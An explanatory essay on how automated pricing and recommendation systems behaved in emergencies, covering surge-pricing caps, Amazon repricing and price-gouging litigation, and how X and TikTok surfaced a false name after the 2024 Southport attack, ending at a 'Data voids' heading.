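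Michael Sandel's *Justice* (2009) opens with the aftermath of Hurricane Charley in Florida in 2004, when a petrol station sold two-dollar bags of ice for ten dollars. Sandel separates arguments about welfare, freedom and virtue. Supporters of high prices say that they increase supply and respect free choice. Opponents answer that any count of welfare must include people who cannot pay, and that somebody fleeing a hurricane is hardly making a free choice. The argument from virtue is that a good society discourages people from profiting from their neighbours' distress. Evidence that higher fares attract more drivers would not refute this argument. Because an algorithm cannot be greedy, this criticism of surge pricing has to fall on the people who built the system or left it running.

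In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Sandel adds that willingness to pay depends on how much money people have as well as on how much they want something. This is a direct objection to Hall and colleagues' claim about the concert, that surge pricing gave the rides "to those that value them most". Their claim may be close enough to the truth for an evening out, but in an evacuation a rich person with a mild preference for a ride can outbid a poor person who urgently needs one.

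### Caps in New York, New South Wales and Kyiv

A cap allows surge pricing up to a limit. In July 2014 Uber agreed to one with New York's attorney general, who enforces the state's law against price gouging. It took effect immediately and ran for three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*. During an "abnormal disruption of the market", Uber had to keep its prices within the normal range of the previous 60 days. City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* adds that the calculation of this range excluded the three highest prices, which had to come from different days. VentureBeat specified that these were days without emergencies.

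The cap is the highest daily peak multiplier from the last 60 days after the top three are excluded. If the peaks, sorted from highest to lowest, begin 4.9, 3.8, 3.1, 2.8, the cap is 2.8, and a ride that normally costs 20 dollars can cost no more than 56. An app whose prices surged higher in the past two months may charge more in a disaster. If its list began 6.2, 5.0, 4.1, 3.5, the cap would be 3.5.

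Uber capped fares in New York at 2.8 times the normal rate during the blizzard of January 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*. Lyft capped its fares at three times the regular rate. Uber also promised to give its proceeds to the American Red Cross, McMurry (2015) reported in *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies*. In the snowstorm of January 2016, Uber's limits were 3.5 times the normal rate for UberX, its cheaper service, and 2.8 times for Uber Black, according to Hahn's *Uber reaches deal with NY attorney general to cap surge pricing*.

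These limits are generous. The highest multiplier that Chen and his co-authors saw in two weeks in Manhattan was 2.8, so the 2015 cap would not have lowered any fare they recorded. It would have cut the fares near the Sydney siege, but not the 2.1 multiplier that a rider complained of in London. New York's caps removed the extreme fares and left ordinary surges alone. If the work on wild goose chases is right, that is a sensible place to set a cap, though it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a doubled fare after an attack is wrong in itself.

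The New York agreement also depended on somebody recognising a disruption. The events City A.M. lists include severe weather, power shortages, strikes, civil disorder and emergencies that lead to an official declaration, which may come only after an attack is over.

New South Wales has tried to shorten that delay. On 8 March 2023, Sydney's trains stopped while commuters were heading home, and some Uber rides that usually cost 40 Australian dollars went up to 500, according to 1News' *Uber surge prices to be capped in NSW* (2023). Uber apologised and promised refunds. It also blamed the state's transport agency, saying the agency had not told it about the shutdown until well after the trains stopped, SBS's *'One line of code' could have fixed Uber's surge pricing* reported.

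Under the agreement that followed, Uber joined the state's official process for responding to transport incidents. Its security team now has a direct contact in the Transport Management Centre and, Uber says, receives real-time updates. Uber limits surge pricing in the affected area until other transport is in place and demand has fallen, but keeps some surge to attract drivers. NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* gives no figure for the limit, but The Daily Aus' *Uber will limit surge pricing in NSW* puts it at double the normal fare. The direct contact may matter more than the limit. By its own account, Uber had already monitored public transport around the clock for several years, and some passengers still saw fares of 500 dollars.

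The newest and tightest of these limits comes from a memorandum that Ukraine's government signed in October 2026 with the ride-hailing services Uber, Bolt, Uklon and OPTI. During air raid alerts and transport stoppages in Kyiv, fares may exceed the base rate by at most 75%, according to 24 Канал's *Таксі під час тривог не зможе дорожчати безмежно* (2026), so a ride that normally costs 200 hryvnias can cost up to 350. The limit lasts for at least two hours after the most serious alerts end, because people still have to get home and the metro may not be running. A day after the announcement, Regionews.UA's *Меморандум не допоміг* ("The memorandum did not help", 2026) reported that fares had risen again during alerts. A day is too short to judge the agreement, and the agreement allows some increase.

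The table shows how each limit affects the hundred people and forty cars. With the roads open, the fare settles at 2.5 times normal unless a cap keeps it lower.

| Limit on the multiplier | Most a 20-dollar ride can cost | Rides and requests, roads open | Rides and requests, behind a cordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (surge off) | $20 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| 1.75 (Kyiv, 2026) | $35 | 55 of 85 | 40 of 85 |
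| 2 (New South Wales, as reported) | $40 | 60 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| 2.8 (New York, 2015) | $56 | 70 of 70 | 40 of 64 |
| 3.5 (New York, 2016, UberX) | $70 | 70 of 70 | 40 of 50 |
| None | No maximum | 70 of 70 | 40 of 40 |

When the roads are open, nobody loses a ride under the New York caps, but fifteen people do under Kyiv's limit. Behind a cordon, nobody loses a ride under any of the caps. The table doesn't account for wild goose chases, in which drivers travel long distances to pick up riders. These could reduce the number of rides wherever requests far exceed cars. Different assumptions about riders and drivers would also change the numbers.

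### Drivers who create their own shortages

Another weakness of caps comes from drivers. According to press reports, Uber drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington switched off their apps together, waited for the algorithm to register a shortage, and came back online to collect the higher fare. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-driver game to show when this pays.

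Suppose the normal fare is $20, a surge can add up to $20 more, and there are on average 1.5 customers for two drivers. If both drivers stay online, each has a 75% chance of getting a customer and earns an average of $15. If one goes offline, the fare rises to $26.67. The driver who stayed online takes the first customer, and the other comes back online to take the second if there is one, earning an average of $13.33. If both go offline, the fare reaches $40 and each earns an average of $30. A driver therefore gains by going offline only if the other does too. With an average of 1.8 customers, though, a driver gains by going offline whatever the other does, because there will almost certainly be a customer left.

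Capping the surge makes it less profitable for drivers to go offline to raise fares, but they still have a reason to do it. If the surge can add only $5 and there are 1.9 customers, a driver who goes offline alone still earns $20.13 on average, against $19 if both drivers stay online. Schröder and colleagues conclude that limiting the surge is not an effective response, and that it may make shortages worse where riders are very sensitive to price. This is probably because a very high fare would drive those riders away and leave the drivers with nothing, so a cap makes going offline less risky.

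Schröder and his co-authors also collected about 28 million price estimates for 137 Uber routes in 59 urban areas in mid-2019. Several places, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, had the same repeated short surges as the Washington airport. This suggests that drivers caused those surges too, but prices alone cannot show it. The research does not cover emergencies, when the shortage is usually real and drivers have no need to fake one. It is more relevant to permanent caps than to a limit that lasts for one night. Schröder and his co-authors prefer shared rides and better public transport as remedies because they give people another way to travel when fares jump, but an attack or a train failure can make public transport unavailable.

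## What happened to automated prices for essentials, travel and housing?

Uber sets all its fares itself, so it can end a surge across a city with one decision. Amazon sets prices only for the goods it sells from its own stock. Outside businesses, called third-party sellers, can offer the same goods on the same product page, and many of them set their prices with repricing software that adjusts them automatically based on rivals' prices.

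### Repricing rules and the Buy Box

Most repricers are simple. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, describe them as sets of if-then rules that sellers usually configure themselves. Amazon's *Automate pricing* describes how the company's own free tool works today. A seller must enter a minimum price and may enter a maximum, and the tool usually processes price changes within 15 minutes. The seller can set it to stay below, match or go slightly above either the lowest price on Amazon or the Featured Offer price.

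The Featured Offer, long known as the Buy Box, is the offer a shopper accepts by clicking "Buy Now" or "Add to Cart". By some estimates, 80% of Amazon's customers buy this way, according to *Why Am I Paying $60 for That Bag of Rice on Amazon.com?*, an April 2020 article in The Markup, an American technology news site. Amazon keeps its formula for choosing the winner secret, but people in the trade say it includes delivery speed, ratings and stock as well as price. A seller with excellent ratings may therefore win while charging more than a rival, which is one reason to choose a "slightly above" rule.

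A well-stocked, cheap seller normally keeps other sellers' prices down, but in an emergency it often runs out first, and shoppers then see the next offer. On 14 April 2020, Amazon was selling a case of minestrone for its usual $38. By midday the next day, Amazon had sold out, and the only offer left was $60 from a third-party seller. The displayed price had risen by 58%, possibly without any seller changing its price.

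The sell-out can also set off the rules of the sellers who remain. Suppose three sellers offer the same hand sanitiser. Seller C charges a fixed $10. Seller A's software charges 10% more than the lowest rival price, seller B's software matches the lowest rival price, and both have a ceiling of $40. While C has stock, A charges $11 and B charges $10, and nothing moves. Then C sells out:

1. A's only rival is now B, at $10, so A stays at $11.
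2. B's only rival is A, so B goes up to $11.
3. A goes to $12.10, and B matches it.
4. After n rounds, both charge 10 × 1.1ⁿ dollars, until the 15th round takes them to their $40 ceilings.

If each update takes 15 minutes, the climb lasts about seven and a half hours. Prices would climb even if A and B had full warehouses and nobody bought a bottle. If A charges a times B's price and B charges b times A's, prices rise when a × b is greater than 1 and fall when it is less. If B undercut A by 5%, a × b would be 1.045 and prices would still rise, but at 10% it would be 0.99 and they would slowly fall. When C restocks at $10, A and B drop back at their next updates.

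Without a set maximum, an automated price can keep rising with no obvious limit. The Markup mentions two algorithms that drove the price of a science textbook to $24 million. A maximum prevents that, but a seller who sets one at $40 on a quiet day, when the price never goes above $12, has little reason to think hard about the number.

Such climbs may still be unusual. Hillenbrand and colleagues had people build repricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Pairs of rules then competed for 50 periods, setting prices from 2 to 10, and the cheaper seller made the sale. Prices rose when the dashboard displayed a warning about price wars, and were highest when it included a ready-made rule that reciprocated a rival's price changes. But the increase came mainly from higher starting prices and less aggressive rules, and prices stayed roughly level on average within a game. The experiment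 had no shortages and no third seller who could run out of stock, so it is better evidence about ordinary competition than about March 2020.

### Prices on Amazon during the pandemic

The Markup took its figures from Keepa, a website that records Amazon's prices over time. A five-pound bag of Nishiki rice had long cost about $10. It rose to $30 in March 2020, reached $59.99 at 9 pm on 21 March, and had fallen to about $20 by 24 April. Eight packs of Barilla spaghetti went from around $10 to $49.25, and eight jars of Skippy peanut butter from $12.52 to $45. Mask prices had risen earlier and further. WGBH's *Are High Mask Prices the Problem or the Solution* (2020) cites Keepa's record of a 30-pack of 3M's N95 masks priced at $199.95 in late February, compared with a normal price of about $15.

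These are striking cases that reporters chose, so they don't show what happened to the typical product. The same is true of *Prime Gouging*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen. It lists 15 essential products that Amazon itself had sold at high prices by August 2020, and ten from third-party sellers. The group used price trackers and its own checks of the site, but the "expected" price was often what another retailer charged. For example, the report compares Amazon's corn starch at $8.99 with a price of 89 cents elsewhere, which doesn't establish that Amazon had raised its price.

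Public Citizen's summary table of ten products also overstates eight of the price increases by 100 percentage points, because it gives the new price as a percentage of the old one. Toilet paper at $36.39, compared with $6.89, is an increase of 428%, not 528%.

The US PIRG Education Fund, another consumer group, made a broader comparison. *1 Year Later* (Brombach, 2021) compared the prices of 750 Amazon listings, 50 in each of 15 categories, on 1 December 2019 and 1 December 2020. Prices had risen by more than 20% on 409 listings and had at least doubled on 136. Amazon directly sold about one in seven of the 409. Brombach used the listings that trackers had followed longest, which leaves out sellers who arrived to exploit the pandemic. The report does not compare these increases with those in an ordinary year, so it cannot show how many of the prices would have risen anyway.

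### Scarcity, gouging or runaway software

A high price in these records could come from a real shortage, a seller's decision to exploit one, or automated pricing rules that raised prices in response to each other. In some cases, the seller clearly chose to exploit a shortage. Quartz's *Amazon turns in its own sellers for Covid-related price gouging* describes a man who bought hundreds of boxes of N95 masks at a hardware shop in Anchorage for $21.98 each and sold 477 packs on Amazon for about $90 each. Alaska's attorney general sued him, and he did not dispute the basic facts in his court filings.

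In *Seller reputation and price gouging*, Cabral and Xu (2021) found that third-party sellers charged 2.4 times Amazon's 2019 price for 3M masks between mid-January and March 2020. When Amazon itself was out of stock, sellers who were new to the product raised their prices by 178%, while those who had sold it before the pandemic raised theirs by 56.7%. Cabral and Xu attribute the gap to reputation, because established sellers have future customers to lose.

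Scarcity alone doesn't easily explain that pattern, since both groups faced the same shortage. The pattern fits deliberate gouging by newcomers, but pricing software could also have produced it if the two groups used different rules or ceilings. Cabral and Xu measured prices, not how sellers set them.

The evidence that software pushed prices up automatically is mostly testimony. Chris McCabe, a consultant who helps suspended sellers get their accounts back, told Quartz that many had used repricing software inexpertly and let prices "keep going up and up". Christo Wilson, one of the researchers who measured Uber's surges, has also studied Amazon's sellers, and he asked The Markup whether a $20 bottle of Purell reflected a lack of stock or whether every seller's algorithm had raised the price to its maximum. Brombach's list includes a used computer monitor that went from $200 to $4,200.17.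 Working from home made monitors scarcer, but hardly enough to explain a 21-fold increase, and such an odd figure looks more like a formula's output than a price someone expected to get.

More frequent price records could make it easier to tell the causes apart. If two sellers take turns raising their prices by the same percentage, each is probably following the other. A sudden drop when a cheaper rival restocks also suggests an automated rule, while a single jump to $90 looks more like a person's decision. Daily averages obscure these patterns, and Brombach's two dates, a year apart, can't show them. Only the sellers' settings, or Amazon's logs of them, could confirm the cause. Even then, several causes may combine, as when a shortage leads software to raise prices up to a limit a person chose.

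### Amazon's reply, and the offers it removed

Amazon told The Markup that "sellers set their own product prices", and that it monitored prices around the clock and removed offers that broke its policy. The policy forbids prices "significantly higher than recent prices offered on or off Amazon". By late April 2020 Amazon had removed nearly 4,000 accounts. By June it reported 6,000 suspended accounts and more than 500,000 removed offers, according to Fortune (2020).

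This answer does not cover goods that Amazon sold itself. VICE News' *Amazon Says It Was Not Price Gouging During the Pandemic* reports a spokesperson's reply after Public Citizen published its findings. The spokesperson said that the ban on gouging included those goods, that Amazon's systems aimed to "meet or beat" competitors' best price, and that staff quickly fixed any errors. The article also gives a new total of over a million removed offers. A system that matches competitors' best price will raise its own if they raise theirs or if the cheapest competitors sell out. That could explain some of Amazon's own price increases without anyone having decided to profit from the virus, but not a price well above what a competitor with stock was charging that day.

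Critics disagree about whether Amazon removed too much or too little. Paul Rafelson, a lawyer who specialises in online commerce, told Quartz that Amazon could have cancelled every mask listing whose price rose by more than 10 or 20%. McCabe complained of "tons of false positives", meaning suspensions of sellers who had not gouged. The Mercatus Center's *Amazon and Other Online Retailers Should Reexamine Pricing Policies* argues that suppressing high-priced listings keeps goods from people who need them.

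The timing of the mask shortage partly supports that last argument. Amazon was out of stock most of the time from the second half of February, and established sellers ran out in early March. New sellers stopped selling soon afterwards, mostly because of Amazon's crackdown, according to Cabral and Xu's summary of their research. The removals took away expensive masks when few cheaper ones were left. Cabral and Xu suggest a milder rule, under which new sellers could not charge more than established ones. Once the established sellers had sold out, Amazon would have to use their last prices as the limit.

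### Air fares before hurricanes, rents after fires

Before Hurricane Irma reached Florida in September 2017, travellers posted screenshots of steep fares out of the state. One widely shared complaint was about a fare that had risen from $547 to more than $3,200. Airlines divide the seats on a flight into fare classes, and their software controls how many seats are on sale in each. When thousands of people book at once, the cheap classes sell out and the expensive last-minute ones remain. Staff had set the fares beforehand, and the software determined which ones travellers saw. People at the airlines then intervened, with JetBlue capping fares on direct flights out of Florida at $99 and Delta setting a limit of $399.

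After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, some price increases were clearly human decisions. California's attorney general charged an estate agent with raising the rent on a house by 38% after a couple who had lost their home applied for it. Increases on short lets are harder to classify, because a listing's price alone does not show whether the host or a pricing tool raised it. Hosts on Airbnb can set a nightly price themselves or switch on Smart Pricing, which adjusts the price with demand between limits they have chosen. In July 2025 the city sued Airbnb, alleging that the platform had allowed illegal increases on at least 2,000 properties.

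### What price-gouging laws forbid

The United States has no federal law against price gouging, but 37 states and the District of Columbia have their own, according to Justice Whitener (2024) in *Greenberg v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a Washington State Supreme Court ruling. Most of these laws take effect when an event disrupts the market, typically once an official declares an emergency. Some cover only listed essentials, while others cover anything on sale. Virginia's list, which Public Citizen quotes, includes water, food, medical supplies, lodging and transport. States largely cannot apply these laws to air fares, because a 1978 federal law bars them from regulating airlines' prices.

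All the laws compare the price during the emergency with the price before it, and they differ in how much of an increase they allow:

- Some set a percentage, generally between 10 and 25%.
- Some forbid "excessive" or "unconscionable" prices, and mostly let sellers argue that their own costs went up.
- A few ban any increase at all.

Which earlier price a state uses as the baseline matters more when software reacts quickly. Suppose that a month before a hurricane, bottled water costs $10. A week before, the forecast has already pushed the price to $14, and during the emergency it is $15. Under a 10% limit, $15 is illegal in a state that looks back 30 days, where the maximum is $11, but legal in a state that looks back seven days, where the maximum is $15.40. Repricing software that responds to the forecast can therefore raise the permitted price before the law takes effect.

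A percentage limit applies whether a person or a program chose the price, because it compares only two numbers. The seller in the sanitiser example who reached $40 would have broken the limit without knowing. Software also makes it harder to use the usual defence of higher costs. A shop that pays its supplier more can show the invoice, but a seller whose price rose only because a rival's did has no added cost to show. Under the vaguer laws, a court might treat an unnoticed increase more leniently than a deliberate one.

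It is less clear who should be held responsible for the price. In 2020 Amazon called for a federal law that would apply to "the party who actually sets the price". Public Citizen objected that this would protect Amazon from liability for its third-party sellers. The phrase is also hard to apply to automated repricing, because the seller picks the rule, a rival's price is the input, and Amazon's tool may calculate the result.

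Online prices are also harder for a state to regulate, because a seller on Amazon usually charges the same price across the country. When Kentucky's attorney general pursued local Amazon sellers in 2020, a federal court blocked him at the request of their trade group, finding that the state was probably regulating prices outside its borders. An appeals court lifted that order in 2021.

### Greenberg v. Amazon

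Five shoppers from California, Arizona and North Carolina sued Amazon in Washington, where it has its headquarters. The state has no price-gouging statute, and they sued under its general Consumer Protection Act, which forbids "unfair" business practices. One of them, Alvin Greenberg, who was 74 and had asthma, paid $58.19 for three bottles of bleach in April 2020, 168% more than they had cost on 31 January. Another, Christina King, had recently finished chemotherapy and paid $90 for two packs of disinfectant wipes. Amazon itself sold the wipes, whose price had risen by 65%.

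In their complaint, the shoppers say that Amazon's repricing service adjusted prices whenever competitors raised theirs, even if those competitors were gouging, and that Amazon could have switched the service off for particular products. If they are right, Amazon is responsible for leaving the software running, even where no employee chose a price. Uber conceded much the same in its apology for the Sydney surge.

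The federal judge asked the state's Supreme Court how to interpret the Act, and it answered in August 2024. The court held that price gouging of the kind the shoppers described may be an unfair practice, but that the Act does not automatically forbid increases of 15% or more on consumer goods in an emergency. A judge or a jury may decide whether a price was unfair, depending on whether the parties dispute what the company did. Whitener called the holdings narrow because the court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true.

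Amazon tried again to have the case dismissed, arguing that the law was too vague when applied to prices. On 5 January 2026 the federal judge, Robert Lasnik, found this "unpersuasive", according to Reuters' *Amazon must face price gouging lawsuit, US judge rules* (2026). He thought it plausible that shortages and health advice had left shoppers with no real alternative to Amazon. Hagens Berman's *Court Denies Amazon's Motion to Dismiss Consumers' Lawsuit Regarding Price-Gouging* (2026), a statement by the shoppers' lawyers, adds that the judge pointed to internal documents showing that Amazon had designed systems to deal with excessive prices. This made it harder for the company to argue that nobody could tell what an excessive price was.

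The lawyers want to represent everyone who bought emergency goods at unfair prices between 31 January 2020 and 20 October 2022. They plan to use experts and Amazon's records to work out which prices were unfair, and both sides are now fighting over those records. In December 2025 the shoppers asked the judge to penalise Amazon for destroying documents. According to Top Class Actions (2025), the judge had already noted that Amazon waited nearly six months after the complaint before telling any employees to keep pricing records. The shoppers say several key employees have almost no emails or messages from the period. Such messages could help show whether staff knew the software was raising prices and chose to leave it on.

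Amazon denies that it failed to preserve evidence. Law360's *Steinberg et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, which follows the case under its newer name, records that the company asked the judge on 19 May 2026 to refuse the penalties. Amazon had also gone to court in February to obtain the shoppers' documents. The rulings on dismissal decided only that the shoppers' case could proceed, not whether any of Amazon's prices broke the law.

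## What did recommendation systems show people during shootings, riots and the pandemic?

Prices leave a public trail, so the shoppers suing Amazon could compare what bleach cost in April with what it cost in January. Feeds are harder to check, because everyone sees a different one and only the platform has the full logs. A false story also has two ways of spreading. People post it, repost it and send it to friends, as they would on a platform with no ranking at all. The platform's software may then show it to people who would not otherwise have come across it. The view count under a post combines the two:

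views = views from users' own sharing + views the system added

The second term covers views that would not have happened if the platform had listed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Only that term measures the recommender's contribution, but most figures published after a crisis are totals.

### The Southport attack and the riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls and injured several others at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The media could not legally name him because of his age.

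The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, traced how claims about the attacker spread. In a LinkedIn post, a man who said his children had been at the class called the attacker a migrant. An X user shared a screenshot of the post, adding the name "Ali al-Shakati" and the claim that the attacker was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. ISD's *From rumours to riots* (2024) found no earlier use of the name. Channel3 Now, a small website posing as a news outlet, then published the name in an article, which larger accounts cited, including one with 2.8 million followers.

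People spread the false name first, and then X's software listed it as "Trending in the UK" in the "What's happening" panel, which suggests topics to users whether or not they follow anyone discussing them. ISD has a screenshot of the listing from before the police denied the name at around midday on Tuesday. A search for "Southport" on X also recommended the account of Laurence Fox, an actor turned political activist. Fox had responded to the false identification by calling for Islam's removal from Britain.

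By 3 pm on Tuesday, X users had mentioned the name "Ali al-Shakati" more than 30,000 times, from over 18,000 accounts. That evening, far-right rioters hijacked a vigil for the victims, attacked the local mosque and fought the police. More than 50 officers reported injuries. About nine hours after the police denial, when an ISD researcher typed only "Southport" into TikTok's search, it still suggested "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" under the heading "Others searched for". Riots spread to other towns and continued into August.

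When ISD repeated the TikTok search on 4 December, the first suggestion was now "southport cover up", according to its written evidence to a parliamentary committee (ISD, 2025).

### What users did and what the platforms added

Users wrote the 30,000 mentions. They averaged fewer than two per account, so the mentions came from many accounts. Some may have been denials, because the count includes posts saying that the name was false.

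Software, not users, put the name in the trending panel and the search suggestions. It detected that many people were typing the name and showed it to people who had not. TikTok's suggestion is a fairly clear misaligned output even by the company's own rules, under which unverified information in an emergency should not go unchecked. The label on the suggestion was probably accurate, since others presumably had searched for those words. The number of searches is a proxy for what people want to know, and in this case relying on it led them to a claim that the police had already denied.

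Screenshots show that these features displayed the name to at least one person, but not how many people saw or clicked it. ISD told the committee that researchers could not gather large-scale evidence because platforms would not give them the data.

The published view counts also conflict. An analysis by *The Independent* put the views of posts containing the false name at more than 420,000, while ISD found a single such post with over 1.4 million, so the two must have counted different things. A third figure, 27 million impressions within 24 hours, covers all posts speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, a refugee or a foreigner, with or without the name.

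Telegram is a useful comparison because recommendation algorithms matter much less there. ISD examined 45,000 messages in 55 British far-right channels over the ten days after the attack. Anti-Muslim hate rose by 276% and anti-migrant hate by 246%. So hate can surge even when ranked feeds play little part, at least among people who have already joined such channels. The figures don't show how the rumour reached people outside these channels, where a recommender would make more difference.

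*When lies go viral* (Munk and Ahmad, 2026), a review of 40 sources on the riots, describes a loop in which falsehoods set off violence, which people then circulated online as proof that the falsehoods were true. Someone streamed one riot live on YouTube, and the recording had nearly 200,000 views 16 hours later.

### Amnesty's reading of X's code

A year after the riots, Amnesty International's *UK: Technical Explainer on X's Recommender System and the 2024 Racist Riots* (2025) argued that X's design had played a central part in spreading the rumour. It relies mainly on the ranking code that Twitter published in March 2023 and the weight that code gave to each predicted reaction.

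Amnesty objected most to the weight on replies, which was 13.5, compared with 0.5 for a like. If the post's author was likely to respond to the reply, the weight was 75. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one, so a post can rise in the feed because it starts a furious argument.

According to the documentation Twitter published with the weights, it originally chose them so that each kind of reaction would contribute about equally to an average post's score, and adjusted them later. Replies are rare, so they need a large weight to contribute as much as likes. Suppose readers like 5% of the posts they see and reply to 0.2%. Likes then contribute 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the average score, and replies contribute 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.027. A post that draws far more replies than usual does gain a lot, as Amnesty feared, but replies do not dominate the score of a typical post.

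The code also multiplied paying accounts' scores by about four when showing their posts to followers and by about two when showing them to people who didn't follow them. If a paying account posted a rumour and a non-paying account posted a correction, the correction needed about twice the underlying score to rank level with the rumour in the feed of someone who followed neither. Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist whom Twitter had once banned, was among the paying users.

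Amnesty found nothing in the ranking code that assessed whether a post was false or dangerous before boosting it, apart from separate filters for posts that break X's rules. It argued that the system notices harm only once users report a post, typically after it has gone viral. This is partly mistaken, because the weight on reports, −369, applies to the *predicted* probability of a report. Take a post that a reader has a 1% chance of replying to and a 4% chance of liking:

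0.01 × 13.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.155

If the system also predicts a 1 in 2,000 chance that this reader will report the post, it subtracts about 0.185 from the score, which falls below zero even if nobody has reported the post yet.

A narrower version of Amnesty's concern still holds. The system learns to predict reports from past ones, and a new rumour may not resemble anything people have reported before. It also makes a separate prediction for each reader. For a reader who agrees with the post, the chance of a report might be 1 in 100,000, which subtracts less than 0.004 from the post's score. The penalty would then hide the post from people likely to object but leave it high in the feeds of people likely to believe it.

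### Code is not a measurement of reach

Amnesty also examined 292 posts and reposts from Robinson's account between 3 and 8 August 2024. By the end of that period, 15% of them had passed a million views, although the account had about 900,000 followers. Amnesty also looked at a post by Lucy Connolly, who called for people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers and later went to prison for it. The post got 310,000 views, although her account had fewer than 9,000 followers.

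Amnesty International reasonably inferred that the algorithm had probably helped the post spread, but a post can also get more views than its author has followers because other people repost it or journalists link to it. Amnesty acknowledges that resharing and the extra activity during a crisis could both have contributed. Without X's logs, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 310,000 views came through Connolly's sympathisers and how many through the recommender.

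Another difficulty is that Amnesty used weights from 2023 to explain a feed from July 2024. Platforms often change such weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and Twitter had already updated the file once by the time that commentary appeared. Published code may also be out of use. When Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 release, they found leftovers from 2023 that the live system no longer used. They also found 13 points at which the live system depended on a model, list or setting that X had not published. One published setting counts against Amnesty's account, because by default the 2025 code cuts by a quarter the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, though X can override that figure.

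X did not reply to a letter that Amnesty sent on 18 July 2025. Amnesty had asked whether the company had changed its ranking since 2023, and whether it had made the false name less prominent or used any emergency measures during the riots.

According to the report, nobody can fully reconstruct from public code how X ranked posts during the riots. Amnesty International UK (2025) headlined its press release with the claim that X "created a 'staggering amplification of hate'", but further down it quotes its chief executive, Sacha Deshmukh, calling it "highly likely" that the algorithm had amplified falsehoods. The evidence supports Deshmukh's more cautious wording better than the headline.

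### Do replies really favour falsehoods?

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) draw a different conclusion from the same code. They rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranking system and tested it on posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up an average of 33.0% of reactions to posts linking to low-credibility websites and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones. If that pattern holds generally, weighting replies heavily should help reliable sources.

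Li and Gao blame the way the system adds up all the reactions, which lets many quick ones make up for a lack of considered ones. Suppose the system predicts that 30% of readers will like a post, 10% will repost it and none will reply. With a weight of 0.5 on likes and 1 on reposts, the post scores 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Another post, with predictions of 10% for likes, 2% for reposts and 1.3% for replies, scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.18, which is also 0.25. The two posts therefore get the same exposure, even though the first is predicted to get no replies.

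In a simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the system predicted enough replies and quotations reduced the advantage considerably without reducing engagement.

This weakens Amnesty's argument about replies but doesn't settle what happened after Southport. Li and Gao judged credibility by the websites that posts linked to, so they could not classify a post that gave a false name but no link. An accusation about the killing of children might also draw many more replies than a dubious article about an election.

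### How X ranks posts in 2026

X has since replaced much of this system. In January 2026 it published code for a new ranking model built on the architecture of its AI model Grok, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann judged the release less transparent than it looked. Researchers who spoke to Engadget were also unimpressed.

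In August X published the weights, which its description in May had left out. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the release also covers filtering systems, and outsiders can run the ranking model. Li and Gao note that the weight on a reply fell from 13.5 to 5. Later values come from the commentator Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model. His thread, *X AI Algorithm Update*, covers the changes up to about the start of December.

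| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 | Worth in likes, 2023 | Weight in 2026 | Worth in likes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 | 5 (August) | About 7 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (included blocks and mutes) | −148 | −55.72 | About −79 |
| Report | −369 | −738 | −234 | About −330 |

In X's ranking, a reply now counts for about a quarter as many likes as it did in 2023, although a reply between two people who follow each other gets 20 points. The penalty for a likely report has also shrunk relative to a like. X has added labels for posts that solicit replies, and according to its description, predicted replies to those posts don't count toward their ranking. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in use, because one switch is missing from the public code.

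Two other features matter more for breaking news. X tests new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to strangers within the first two hours or the first 200 views. This helps unknown writers, but in an emergency it also means strangers see claims before anyone has had time to check them. X has also written a rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this pattern "negativity". The rule was switched off in the code Mick read.

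### Comparing a ranked feed with a plain one

To measure what a recommender adds, researchers need to know what people would have seen without it. On X, they can compare two feeds. "For You" is ranked and includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while "Following" shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,120 synthetic accounts on X in 2024. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed, and polarising posts were 32.3% more common. If 10 of every 100 posts in Following were toxic, about 14 would be toxic in For You. The experiment compared the two feeds within each account, so differences between users cannot explain the gap. However, the synthetic accounts did not necessarily follow the mix of people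 that a real user would.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or a ranked feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users more active and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching the other way had little effect on their views. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the ranked feed also contained more posts from activists and pushed down traditional news outlets.

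These experiments make Amnesty's account more plausible because they measured the kind of bias that Amnesty inferred from the code, though neither took place in Britain during the riots. The demotion of news outlets may be the most relevant finding for emergencies, because police denials often reach the public through those outlets.

### Data voids

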